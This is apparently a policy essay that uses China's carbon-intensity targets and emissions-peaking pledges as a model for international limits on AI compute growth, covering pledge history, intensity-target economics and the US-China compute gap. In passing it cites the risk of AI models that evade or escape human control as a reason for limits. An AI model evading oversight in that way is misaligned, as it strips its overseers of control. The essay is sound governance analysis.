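# Carbon-intensity targets and emissions peaking pledges as a model for limits on AI compute growth

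## Absolute caps, relative targets and the case for limiting compute

A carbon-intensity target limits how much carbon dioxide a country emits per unit of economic output. A peaking pledge is a promise that a country's total emissions will stop rising by a given date, often with no level stated. Both are softer than an absolute cap, which limits total emissions in tonnes a year, whatever the economy does. For years China answered calls for an absolute cap with the two softer promises. Some researchers and AI company employees want to slow AI development for safety reasons, and governments could in principle write limits on AI computing power in the same forms.

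The three kinds of promise can allow different amounts of emissions from the same country. A hypothetical country emits 1,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has a GDP of $1,000 billion, so its carbon intensity is one kilogram per dollar. Its government could promise to keep emissions at or below today's level for the next ten years, to cut carbon intensity by 40% over that time, or to make emissions peak by year ten. The table gives the emissions, in millions of tonnes, that each promise would allow in year ten.

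| GDP in year ten | Absolute cap at today's level | Intensity cut of 40% | Peak by year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 billion | 1,000 | 900 | no set level |
| $2,000 billion | 1,000 | 1,200 | no set level |
| $3,000 billion | 1,000 | 1,800 | no set level |

If the economy doubles, the country can meet its intensity target and still emit 20% more than before, but if the economy grows by only 50%, the same target is stricter than the cap. The peaking pledge doesn't specify how high emissions can peak. They could grow by 5% a year to about 1,630 million tonnes, and the government would still meet the pledge as long as they rose no further.

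The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty behind the yearly climate summits, leaves legal room for softer promises. Under its governing principle, common but differentiated responsibilities, all countries share the duty to act, but wealthier, high-emitting ones should do more. The treaty has only two categories, developed and developing. Temple Law School's *China's Climate Paradox*, a student commentary, points out that China is still in the second, alongside Burundi and Somalia, although it emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide. Historical emissions give this classification some support. The United States has emitted 537 billion tonnes to China's 312 billion, and about seven times as much per person.

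The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required emissions cuts only from industrialized countries, so China signed it without having to make any. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) describes how politicians in Washington saw that a cap on America alone would put it at a disadvantage against a rival free to burn coal. The United States never ratified the treaty. The exemption that suited Beijing helped prevent ratification in the country the treaty most needed, and a limit on AI that favored the country behind could meet the same resistance. China turns its international pledges into domestic targets through its five-year plans. It has since added dual control of carbon, which covers both carbon intensity and total emissions, with intensity as the main target until emissions peak.

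### Compute and the reasons for limiting it

People in the field use "compute" both for the hardware that runs AI systems and for the amount of calculation done on it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the amount of calculation to the distance a car has traveled, so a chip's performance, in operations per second, would be the car's speed. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. The European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Any limit would have to specify which stages count, since a developer could otherwise shift work to an uncounted one.

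Compute stock is all the AI chips that a country or company holds. Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into equivalents of one widely used chip, Nvidia's H100. The world's stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI at 1.7 million at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years before.

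An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of that rate would take about a month to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, a very large one by 2024 standards. A company with OpenAI's stock of compute could do many such runs at once, though according to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about half its 2025 compute on serving users. A limit on training compute would therefore restrict the size of any single model but leave the owner of the chips free to train more models, run more experiments or serve more customers. A limit on compute stock would restrict all of these activities, including uses that nobody thinks are dangerous.

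The argument for limiting compute begins with scaling laws, which describe how a model's error rate falls smoothly as developers increase training compute, data and model size. Practical abilities follow less predictably. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but scores rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring rather than sudden changes in the models. They may be right, but that is only limited reassurance when the real outcome is also all-or-nothing, such as whether a car crashes. If larger training runs bring abilities that nobody foresaw, some of them may be harmful. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, listed the risks of help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control.

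Compute is also easier to regulate than most things about AI. Developers can estimate it before training and inspectors can check it afterwards, and the largest runs cost so much that a rule covering only them would spare universities and small firms. So far, though, governments have used compute to decide which developers have extra duties, such as reporting. The AI Act and the revoked American order both set thresholds of training compute for this purpose, but neither limits how much compute anyone may use.

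Support for going further has grown inside the companies. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week later the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters whose main concern is existential risk, published *How to pace the US frontier*. By pacing they mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability appear. They list controlling the supply of compute as one option but prefer others, chiefly rules on how companies divide up the compute they already have. They also warn about what is usually called compute overhang, the compute that sits idle or does other work under an international agreement. If the agreement collapsed, developers could turn all of it to AI research at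 once.

A second complication is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute. One estimate in the law journal article is that better algorithms for language models have had the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. Researchers therefore use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. At the estimated rate, a developer's effective compute would still grow about two and a half times a year with a fixed stock of chips.

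Efficiency affects carbon limits and compute limits differently. A tonne of carbon dioxide does not become more potent as technology improves, and climate policy welcomes efficiency because it allows more output per tonne. In AI, efficiency means more capability per operation, and capability is what advocates of a limit want to hold back.

### Where the United States and China stand

The United States currently leads China in both compute and models, but by very different margins.

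The United States has between seven and nine times as much AI compute as China. The firmest basis for this is Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimated in October 2026, from customs and production records, that 72% of AI chips since 2022 have ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Dan Wang, in the November issue of Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, also puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one.

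Smuggling makes all such figures uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which sorts chips by buyer, leaves out smuggled ones. If an agreement started from each side's present stock, negotiators would first have to establish how large China's is.

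The hardware gap shows no sign of closing soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. That figure measures new production, whereas the customs figures measure accumulated chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. American export controls and lower Chinese investment both contribute to the gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

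The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China in raw model capability at about four to eight months in the summer of 2026, and Wang says six to nine. Both estimates are informed judgments about the whole field. The AI Futures Project adds that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and adopting American algorithms.

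A narrower measurement gives a smaller gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best model whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a common index. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights and 93 days a month later, on December 3, 2026, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The method also leaves out unreleased American models, so it probably understates the lead. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, though between open and closed models in general and not between countries. The choice of index matters a lot. In October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported a ranking that placed the Chinese model above the best from OpenAI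 and Google and below only one of Anthropic's.

Epoch AI calculates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. That is 0.4 of an order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten) a year; growth of 0.2 OOM would be 58%. If stocks grow at a similar pace, the sevenfold gap in compute puts China a little over two years behind, while in models it is well under one year behind. Beijing could conclude that a freeze at present levels would make the compute gap permanent, while Washington could conclude that its narrow lead in models leaves little room for an arrangement that lets China catch up.

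### From carbon to compute

A few writers have compared climate policy with limits on AI. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, written for the World Economic Forum in February 2026, uses the European Union's emissions trading system as a model. Regulators there cap total emissions, and companies trade permits under the cap. Emissions covered by the system have fallen by about 47% since 2005. Christoph would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and require fewer permits from developers with better safeguards. He concedes that "Compute is not harm" and that companies might split up their runs to stay under a threshold.

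Perlo, writing in Tech Policy Press, compares AI diplomacy with climate diplomacy. Climate summits took 21 years to produce the Paris Agreement, whose emissions cuts are not binding, and Perlo wants governments to start negotiating on AI before the science is settled. But he notes that the dispute over China's status as a developing country was never as much a matter of national security as the AI race is, and that only a few countries hold the most advanced compute, whereas every country emits carbon. Having fewer parties should make an agreement easier to reach, but the security stakes should make it harder.

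Online forum users have also drawn parallels. None of this is a government proposal, and neither Christoph nor Perlo considers an intensity target or a peaking pledge for compute.

In principle, these climate targets translate easily into limits on compute. An absolute cap becomes a fixed ceiling on training compute or compute stock that is the same for every party. An intensity target becomes a compute ratio rule, which limits compute relative to something else, such as GDP or a company's total compute. A peaking pledge becomes a deferred compute peak, which lets one country's compute, usually the trailing power's, grow until a set date or level, after which it must stop growing. A fourth option, the growth-rate cap, restricts how fast compute may grow each year but sets no final ceiling. It matches neither of China's two promises exactly, but like them it lets the total go on rising.

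Whether limits on compute are worth negotiating depends on two questions that the climate record can only partly answer. The first is whether a country that is behind in AI would accept only relative or deferred limits, as China long did with carbon. The second is whether limits that allow compute to keep growing, while algorithms also improve, would do much to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

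## What China has pledged since 2009, and why it preferred relative targets

China made the first in its series of international climate pledges in November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit. The State Council, China's cabinet, promised to cut the country's carbon intensity by 40% to 45% from its 2005 level by 2020. It called this "a voluntary action based on our own national conditions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's climate pledge raises expectations for Copenhagen summit*. Premier Wen Jiabao took the target to Copenhagen in December. Wen (2009) said in *Build Consensus and Strengthen Cooperation* that it would be mandatory inside China, as part of the national development plan, but that China had attached no conditions to it and had not tied it to any other country's target. A month later Su Wei, a senior official at China's planning agency, listed the target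 among China's "autonomous domestic mitigation actions" in a letter to the UN climate secretariat, quoted by Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries.

The target roughly continued an existing trend. Wen told the summit that carbon intensity had fallen by 46% between 1990 and 2005, or about 4% a year. The new target required a fall of 3.3% to 3.9% a year over the following fifteen years. Critics said that China was promising business as usual. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2009) called this "demonstrably false" and suggested that some critics wanted an excuse for American inaction. Matching the old rate may well have required new policies, since the cheapest cuts are usually made first. But total emissions could keep rising as long as the economy grew by more than about 4% a year, and it was growing at more than twice that rate.

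China made the second kind of promise, a date for peak emissions, in a joint announcement with the United States in November 2014. According to the text printed in China Daily's *China, US promise to reduce emissions* (2014), the United States "intends" to cut its emissions by 26% to 28% below the 2005 level in 2025, while China "intends" to reach a peak in carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to try to peak early. China did not specify an emissions level for the peak. The White House's *FACT SHEET* also lists a Chinese target of about a 20% share for non-fossil energy by 2030. The American government openly accepted the asymmetry between the two countries' pledges, and both presidents endorsed common but differentiated responsibilities as a principle for the Paris agreement, which was then under negotiation.

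China combined the two pledges in its formal submission for Paris on June 30, 2015, which its State Council published in full. By 2030 it would cut carbon intensity by 60% to 65% from the 2005 level, and emissions would peak around the same year. China also argued in the submission that developed countries should adopt "absolute quantified emissions reduction targets" for their whole economies. Developing countries, with money and technology from developed ones, should undertake "diversifying enhanced mitigation actions", a phrase that could cover almost any measure. China therefore supported absolute targets, but for countries that had already industrialized.

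In 2020 President Xi Jinping tightened both promises a little. He raised the intensity cut to "over 65%", moved the peak from "around 2030" to "before 2030", and added a goal of carbon neutrality before 2060. China filed the new version with the UN in 2021, still without specifying the level at which emissions would peak.

China changed the form of its pledges in September 2025. In *Honoring Commitments with Concrete Actions and Jointly Writing a New Chapter*, a video address to a UN climate summit, Xi (2025) announced that China would cut economy-wide net greenhouse gas emissions by 7% to 10% from peak levels by 2035, "striving to do better". China (2025) filed the pledge with the UN on November 3. The pledge covers methane and other gases as well as carbon dioxide, and it contains no new intensity target. *Q&A* (2025), by the British climate news site Carbon Brief, describes it as the first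 Chinese pledge to put an absolute limit on emissions. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told Carbon Brief that it was "a big psychological jump for the Chinese", who had until then promised only to contain emissions growth.

Officials had been preparing the jump since at least 2023, when China agreed in a joint statement with the Biden administration that its 2035 pledge would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. A vice-premier confirmed this at the 2024 climate summit. The size of the cut may have come from a January 2025 study, cited by Carbon Brief, in which researchers at Chinese government institutions and leading universities proposed cutting energy-related carbon dioxide by about 10% from the 2030 level and expected a peak in 2028 or 2029.

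### Targets at home

China set ratio targets in its five-year plans before it pledged them internationally. The plan that began in 2006, three years before Copenhagen, included a target for energy use per unit of GDP. The table gives the national targets, which come from the Center for Global Sustainability (2026) at the University of Maryland and, for the latest plan, from *Q&A* (Patel, 2026), an explainer also written for Carbon Brief.

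| Five-year plan | Cut in energy use per unit of GDP | Cut in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 20% | no target |
| 2011–2015 | 16% | 17% |
| 2016–2020 | 15% | 18% |
| 2021–2025 | 13.5% | 18% |
| 2026–2030 | no target | 17% |

China also tried to control totals, not just ratios. Climate Cooperation China's *Work Plan for Accelerating the Establishment of a Dual Control System*, from a German-funded climate program, traces the management of both total energy consumption and energy intensity back to the 1980s. Chinese policymakers call this pair "dual control of energy". In its 2015 submission, China listed "to control total coal consumption" among its domestic measures, but it gave no figure and did not make this a headline pledge.

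Limits on energy were flawed as climate policy because they counted a kilowatt-hour from a wind farm the same as one from a coal plant, so a province that built a lot of clean power could still reach its limit. Hu Wentao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whom Li (2026) interviewed for *China unveils plan for faster green transition*, says that such limits could also lead to a "one-size-fits-all approach". In 2021 the leadership therefore proposed replacing dual control of energy with dual control of carbon, according to *China's new work plan for carbon emissions* by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), an independent research group. That year's five-year plan introduced the idea of a cap on total carbon dioxide emissions but gave no number.

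The details followed in August 2024. Dual control of carbon would start in 2026–2030, with intensity as the main target and total emissions as a supplement, according to the State Council's summary, *China to strengthen control over carbon emissions* (2024). After emissions peak, total emissions would become the main target and intensity the supplement, according to Dialogue Earth's *New work plan for controlling carbon emissions*. Some observers had hoped for more. China Policy, a Beijing research firm, notes in *emissions-focussed dual control scheme coming in 15th 5-year plan* (2024) that a start by 2025 would have allowed China to name a year and a quantity for its peak. The State Council instead put off binding absolute targets until after the peak.

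The plan for 2026–2030, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, kept to that order but perhaps fell slightly short of it. It sets a binding target of cutting carbon intensity by 17% and drops the energy-intensity target, but it doesn't cap total emissions, even as a supplement. If carbon intensity falls at that rate, emissions rise whenever the economy grows by more than about 3.8% a year. *REACTION*, by Climate Action Tracker, a project that rates governments' climate pledges, calculates that emissions could rise by roughly 3% by 2030 if the economy grew by 4.5% a year. With 5% growth, they could rise by about 6%.

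Beijing issued two further documents in the summer of 2026, and neither added a cap on emissions. On July 9 the State Council published an action plan for reaching the peak. Climate Cooperation China's *China sets out how it intends to peak carbon emissions before 2030* (2026) finds that its headline targets, the same 17% and a 25% share for non-fossil energy, remain relative. Many of the sector targets are relative too. Large industrial firms must cut emissions per unit of value added by more than 17%, and the buildings sector must cut direct emissions per unit of floor area by 3%. Coal and oil use should peak by 2030, but the plan doesn't specify the year. In late July, 19 government departments issued a climate plan for the same period. It repeats the 17% and, as Liu (2026) observes in another Carbon Brief *Q&A*, includes no major new targets. Its closest equivalent to an absolute target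 is a goal to build the capacity to cut 30 million tonnes a year of gases other than carbon dioxide, of which China emitted about 2,700 million tonnes in 2021.

Absolute totals already count for more at the provincial level, where the central government asks for commitments it hasn't yet made for the country as a whole. In April 2026 the party and the government issued rules for judging how well provinces are doing on carbon. Xinhua's *China issues assessment measures for carbon peak, neutrality goals* (2026) lists five "control indicators". Three are absolute quantities (total carbon emissions, total coal consumption and total oil consumption), and the other two are the cut in carbon intensity and the non-fossil share. A province that misses even one is rated "unqualified", and the party consults the ratings when it promotes provincial leaders. MERICS (2026), a German research institute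 on China, doubts that the rules will change much until provincial leaders see their counterparts punished.

### Why relative targets

Chinese officials have been fairly open about their reasons. The oldest is that a developing country needs room to grow. Wen told the Copenhagen summit that China's GDP per head had only just passed $3,000, that 150 million Chinese lived below the UN's poverty line, and that the country was industrializing on coal because that was the fuel it had. He used the term "survival emissions" for the emissions of people who had only recently begun to use much energy, and on this view it would be unjust to cap them.

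In 2024 the government made the same argument in legal terms. The UN General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice what states owe one another on climate change, and China responded with a written statement, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2024). China divided emissions into three classes, arguing that rich countries should stop their "luxury emissions" while developing countries should be guaranteed their "survival" and "developmental" ones. It also argued that every person has an equal right to development and therefore to "emission space". An absolute cap imposed from outside would take away some of that space, but an intensity target would not.

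The second reason is historical responsibility. Wen attributed 80% of all carbon dioxide emitted since the Industrial Revolution to developed countries. By 2024 China was using a figure of 57%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same emissions or countries, but a decline would be expected because most of the growth in emissions over those fifteen years came from developing countries, above all China. This may be why the statement to the court puts so much emphasis on emissions per person, where the gap is wider and will last longer. It gives cumulative emissions as 1,250 tonnes per person for the United States and 815 for the European Union. It also cites a projection that puts China at 475 tonnes per person by 2050, or 17% of the American level.

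The treaties partly support this position. The Paris Agreement says that developed countries should take on absolute targets for their whole economies, and it encourages developing ones to "move over time" towards economy-wide targets to reduce or limit emissions. China reads this as letting each developing country decide how and how fast to move. On this reading, a relative target is a stage on the way to an absolute one. China also told the court that countries have a legal duty to make pledges and pursue them, but no duty to achieve them. If that is right, missing even an absolute target would not in itself breach the Paris Agreement.

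A more technical reason is uncertainty about growth. In March 2026, Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action* quoted Teng Fei, who helps run an energy and environment institute at Tsinghua University, on why the new plan had no cap. Teng said that if annual growth is one percentage point higher or lower than expected, the economy is about 5% larger or smaller after five years. For China, that corresponds to 600 to 700 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Rich economies usually grow by 2% to 3% a year with less variation, so their governments can set a cap and know roughly how hard it will be to meet. China's economy is hard to forecast, so a cap there could turn out to be either painful or meaningless. An intensity target avoids this problem because the emissions it allows rise and fall with GDP.

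This justifies avoiding a tight cap better than it justifies having no cap. A government unsure about growth could set a ceiling with some slack, say a billion tonnes above the expected level, and still rule out the worst outcomes. China's habits of target-setting may explain why it did not. Wang Zhongying, who heads a government-affiliated energy institute, told Carbon Brief in 2021 that Chinese policy targets are a "bottom line" that policymakers are "definitely certain" of meeting. A government that sees targets this way will avoid any limit it might exceed in an unexpected boom.

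Critics see the same facts as a refusal to commit. Lauri Myllyvirta, the lead analyst at CREA, told Patel that the 2026–2030 plan continues a policy of expanding clean energy while avoiding "strong measurable emission targets". Myllyvirta's main evidence is that the government has begun to count emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making in its intensity figures. Myllyvirta estimates that the 17% target allows total emissions to rise by 3% to 6% over five years under the new method, but would have required a 2% fall under the old one. The change also brought the official result for the previous plan close to its target, which analysts outside the government say China missed by a wide margin. Climate Action Tracker calls the plan "a missed opportunity" and argues that China soon needs to follow good international practice by moving from intensity targets to absolute ones.

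Teng's partial answer to the figures is that growth of 5% is near the top of what economists expect and a 17% cut in intensity is more like a minimum, so multiplying the two gives something close to the highest emissions the target allows rather than a forecast. That is fair, but the critics' complaint is about what China has committed to do, so the highest permitted figure is the relevant one.

Officials and critics disagree less than their tone suggests. Officials say they want flexibility because China is still developing and its growth is hard to predict, and critics object to that flexibility. The change of accounting method is harder to explain by the official reasons, because neither required the government to revise a measure just as it was about to miss a target. Bland and Wang, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, offer an interpretation that fits both accounts. They think Beijing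 has moved away from top-down targets and is relying on industrial policy, because it expects clean energy to outgrow fossil fuels regardless of the targets.

### Does China accept only relative targets?

Up to 2025, China's international emissions pledges were almost all relative, and people who follow climate diplomacy often say that China accepts only relative targets. The peaking pledge did not fit this description well, because it concerns total emissions.

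China has set absolute limits at home even while resisting them abroad. It has capped total energy and coal use, and the new provincial indicators extend the practice to carbon. Beijing sets these limits, checks compliance and can loosen them when the economy needs it, and no foreign government has a say. This suggests that Chinese leaders object less to absolute limits than to being held to them by other countries, although the lack of a national carbon cap in the 2026–2030 plan shows that they are cautious about such limits at home too.

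The 2035 pledge is the more important exception, because Xi made it to the rest of the world. It is also a very easy target. China named no base year, so the cut is measured from a peak that could still rise. According to Carbon Brief, experts took this as a sign that policymakers were not yet sure emissions had peaked. Climate Action Tracker calculates that the pledge would leave emissions in 2035 at 13.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 28% above the 2010 level, and it expects existing policies to produce similar reductions anyway. Several experts had told Carbon Brief that a cut of 30% from 2023 levels was the least China could do towards limiting warming to 1.5°C, though Teng called that figure "extreme".

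Xi promised an absolute cut only once emissions had more or less stopped growing. Analysis for Carbon Brief found them "flat or falling" from March 2024. People's Daily's *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (2026) reports that the Global Carbon Budget, a yearly scientific assessment, instead shows slow growth for two years and then a 0.9% fall in 2026. By either estimate, emissions were near their peak when Xi made the pledge. Under the July action plan, China's carbon market will likewise introduce absolute caps first in "sectors with stable emissions".

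In 2009 China pledged a carbon-intensity target, in 2014 a date for peak emissions, and in 2025 an absolute cut in emissions. China made each pledge once the pledge had become affordable. The Chinese government would say that developing countries were meant to progress this way under the treaties. A critic would say that China accepted an absolute limit once the limit no longer cost much. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same sequence at about the same time.

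The difference matters more for limits on compute. If Beijing objects to accepting a ceiling while it is still behind, it might agree to one after catching up, but the wait could be much longer if it accepts ceilings only when it no longer wants to grow. Chinese emissions levelled off because clean energy began to replace coal and a property slump reduced demand for steel and cement, whereas nothing comparable is yet replacing AI chips.

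## How an intensity target works, and what China's delivered

A country's carbon dioxide emissions equal its carbon intensity multiplied by its GDP. If GDP grows at an annual rate g for n years, while intensity falls by a total share r, emissions change by

(1 + g)^n × (1 − r) − 1

Here (1 + g)^n is the final size of the economy relative to its starting size, and (1 − r) is the share of the original carbon per unit of output that remains. China's plan for 2026–2030 has n = 5 and r = 0.17. If the economy grows by 5% a year, it will be 1.276 times as large in 2030 as in 2025. Multiplying by 0.83 gives 1.059, so emissions could rise by 5.9%. The table shows the same calculation for other growth rates.

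| Annual GDP growth | GDP in 2030 (2025 = 100) | Emissions allowed in 2030 (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 115.9 | 96.2 |
| 3.8% | 120.5 | 100.0 |
| 4.5% | 124.6 | 103.4 |
| 5% | 127.6 | 105.9 |
| 6% | 133.8 | 111.1 |

If GDP grew by 3.8% a year, the target would require emissions to stay flat, but the leadership wants faster growth. Xi aims to double GDP per head between 2020 and 2035, which would require growth of 4.2% a year, according to *Five key climate questions for China's next 'five-year plan'* (Myllyvirta, 2025). At that rate, the target allows emissions to rise by about 2%.

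The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives GDP growth of 5.0% for 2025 and a 5.0% fall in carbon intensity. Since 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, the official figures imply that emissions fell by about 0.25%. Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months* also points to a small fall. It estimates that a 7% drop in emissions from cement more than offset a 0.1% rise in emissions from fossil fuels.

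### Why economists tie limits to GDP

*Absolute vs. Intensity-Based Emission Caps* (Ellerman and Sue Wing, 2003) starts with the case where future GDP is known with certainty. In that case, a cap and an intensity target are equivalent. If the hypothetical country that promised a 40% cut in intensity were certain to reach a GDP of $1,667 billion, its target would amount to a cap of 1,000 million tonnes. The choice between them matters only because GDP may differ from the forecast.

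To show how much it matters, they modelled Germany in 2010 under its Kyoto-era limit. They expected the economy to grow by 2.4% a year from 1995, and set the cap and the intensity target so that both allowed 215 million tonnes of carbon at that rate. They then simulated a boom with 3.7% annual growth and a slump with 0.7%.

| Germany in 2010 | Boom | Expected growth | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions under the cap (million tonnes of carbon) | 215 | 215 | 215 |
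| Emissions under the intensity target (million tonnes of carbon) | 255 | 215 | 171 |
| Carbon price under the cap (dollars per tonne) | 324 | 148 | 0 |
| Carbon price under the intensity target (dollars per tonne) | 173 | 148 | 122 |
| Loss of economic welfare under the cap | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0 |
| Loss of economic welfare under the intensity target | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Under the cap, the cost more than doubles in a boom and falls to zero in a slump, when emissions stay within the limit without any effort. Under the intensity target, the cost hardly changes, but emissions are 84 million tonnes higher in the boom than in the slump. The intensity target is stricter than the cap in a slump because the country still has to make each unit of output cleaner, with less money to do so.

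A limit can also combine a cap with an intensity target. Ellerman and Sue Wing define a "growth-indexed" limit as (1 − η) × the cap + η × the target intensity × actual GDP. The limit is a pure cap when η is zero and a pure intensity target when η is one. If GDP in the example above reached $2,000 billion, the cap would allow 1,000 million tonnes, the intensity target would allow 1,200 million, and a limit with η = 0.5 would allow 1,100 million. Governments could use such a formula to share the risk of a boom between the economy and the climate, but hardly any have adopted one.

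The benefit of tying an emissions limit to GDP depends on how closely emissions follow GDP. An intensity target allows 1% more emissions when GDP is 1% above the forecast. If emissions would also have been 1% higher, the adjustment is exactly right. If they would have been only 0.5% higher, the target adjusts by twice as much as it should, and *Indexed Regulation* (Newell and Pizer, 2008) shows that this cancels the benefit. If emissions respond even less, a fixed cap is better, at least for modest cuts.

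They applied this test to historical data from 19 high-emitting countries. Their results imply that an unexpected extra 1% of GDP came with about 0.7% more emissions in China and 0.9% more in the United States, so an intensity target suits both. In France and Japan the figure was only about 0.25%. In France this is likely partly because nuclear plants produce most of the electricity, so a boom adds little carbon. Nine of the 19 countries passed the test for modest cuts, and whether a country passed did not depend on its wealth. India, Indonesia and South Africa failed, as did Japan and France.

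Marschinski and Edenhofer (2010), in *Revisiting the Case for Intensity Targets*, reach an equivalent condition by asking how uncertain a country is about the amount it will have to cut. They write ρ for the correlation between surprises in emissions and surprises in GDP. An intensity target reduces the uncertainty only if

ρ > ½ × (target intensity ÷ expected intensity) × (GDP uncertainty ÷ emissions uncertainty)

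where both uncertainties are percentages. Forecasters tend to make errors of about the same size for GDP and emissions, so a rough rule is that ρ should be above 0.5. Even then the benefit is limited. A correlation of 0.75 reduces the uncertainty by at most 34%, and the highest correlation that Newell and Pizer found in any country was 0.74.

Marschinski and Edenhofer also tested the idea on past forecasts. They supposed that in 2000 China, India and Russia had each promised only to stay on the path that a 1999 US government outlook had forecast for 2010, with no intention of cutting anything. The table compares what each form of promise would have required, using a 2009 projection for the actual outcome.

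| Country | Error in emissions forecast | Error in GDP forecast | Result under a cap | Result under an intensity target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29% too low | 30% too low | must cut 2,122 million tonnes | surplus of 62 million tonnes |
| India | 4% too high | 21% too low | surplus of 49 million tonnes | surplus of 433 million tonnes |
| Russia | 10% too low | 42% too low | must cut 187 million tonnes | surplus of 1,000 million tonnes |

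The forecasters underestimated China's GDP and its emissions by almost the same proportion. A cap would have forced China to make an enormous, unplanned cut, while an intensity target would have almost exactly matched China's intention not to cut emissions. China's own case therefore supports its officials' argument from uncertain growth. In India and Russia, GDP beat the forecast but emissions did not keep pace, so an intensity target would have given both countries large surpluses that they could have sold to other countries without cutting anything.

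The opposite case may be worse. If an economy slumps and its emissions do not fall, the government has to make unexpectedly large cuts when it is short of money, and may prefer to break its promise. Partly for this reason, Marschinski and Edenhofer conclude that absolute caps are the more robust choice for a cautious policymaker.

They also found that combined emissions can rise when a country with an intensity target buys emission permits from a country with a cap. The buyer uses the permits to produce more, and the extra output raises its own allowance. An AI agreement that gave the leading power a cap and the trailing power an intensity target could have the same weakness if it let them trade allowances.

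The economic case for ratios also depends on the kind of harm involved. Warming depends on the carbon dioxide that has built up over many decades, so one extra tonne in a given year does about the same damage whether that year's emissions are high or low. Letting emissions vary in return for steadier costs is therefore reasonable. Newell and Pizer find that a carbon tax would be better than either a ratio or a fixed limit. But when damage rises steeply with the quantity, economists prefer a fixed limit. Nobody knows how steeply the risks of AI rise with compute, but anyone who fears a threshold beyond which systems escape human control has a reason to prefer a fixed limit to a ratio.

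### Ratios outside China

The United States, then the world's largest emitter, adopted an intensity target seven years before China did. In 2002, after rejecting the Kyoto Protocol, President George W. Bush set a goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP by 18% over ten years. White House briefing material assumed 3% annual economic growth, and at that rate the target allowed emissions to rise by about 10%. Kyoto would have required the United States to cut its emissions 20% to 30% below the level expected without the protocol.

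The Bush administration presented its target as the start of a path on which emissions would slow, stop growing and then fall. Intensity targets can achieve this in principle. Emissions grow more slowly when intensity starts to fall faster, stop growing when intensity falls as fast as GDP grows, and decline when it falls faster still. Ellerman and Sue Wing point out that a series of intensity targets could follow any path that a series of caps could. The Bush target was lenient because of the number the administration chose. Like the Kyoto commitments, it did not specify what would happen after 2012.

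Critics attacked the target because it was voluntary, weak and expressed as a ratio. Pizer (2005), in *The Case for Intensity Targets*, defends only the ratio, arguing that it is a better way to frame a target. When a country's emissions are bound to rise for some years, its government can still promise to improve the ratio, whereas a cap would have to be either unrealistic or higher than current emissions.

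Argentina offered an intensity target at the UN climate conference of November 1999, although the Kyoto Protocol did not require it to set any target. In the same year Jeffrey Frankel, who had advised President Clinton on economics, proposed tying Kyoto-style caps to economic growth to make them more acceptable to developing countries. Australia also embraced intensity targets, and Canada used them at home though it had accepted a fixed target under Kyoto. Domestic regulators had used ratios for much longer, in rules such as fuel economy standards for cars and limits on the lead in each gallon of gasoline.

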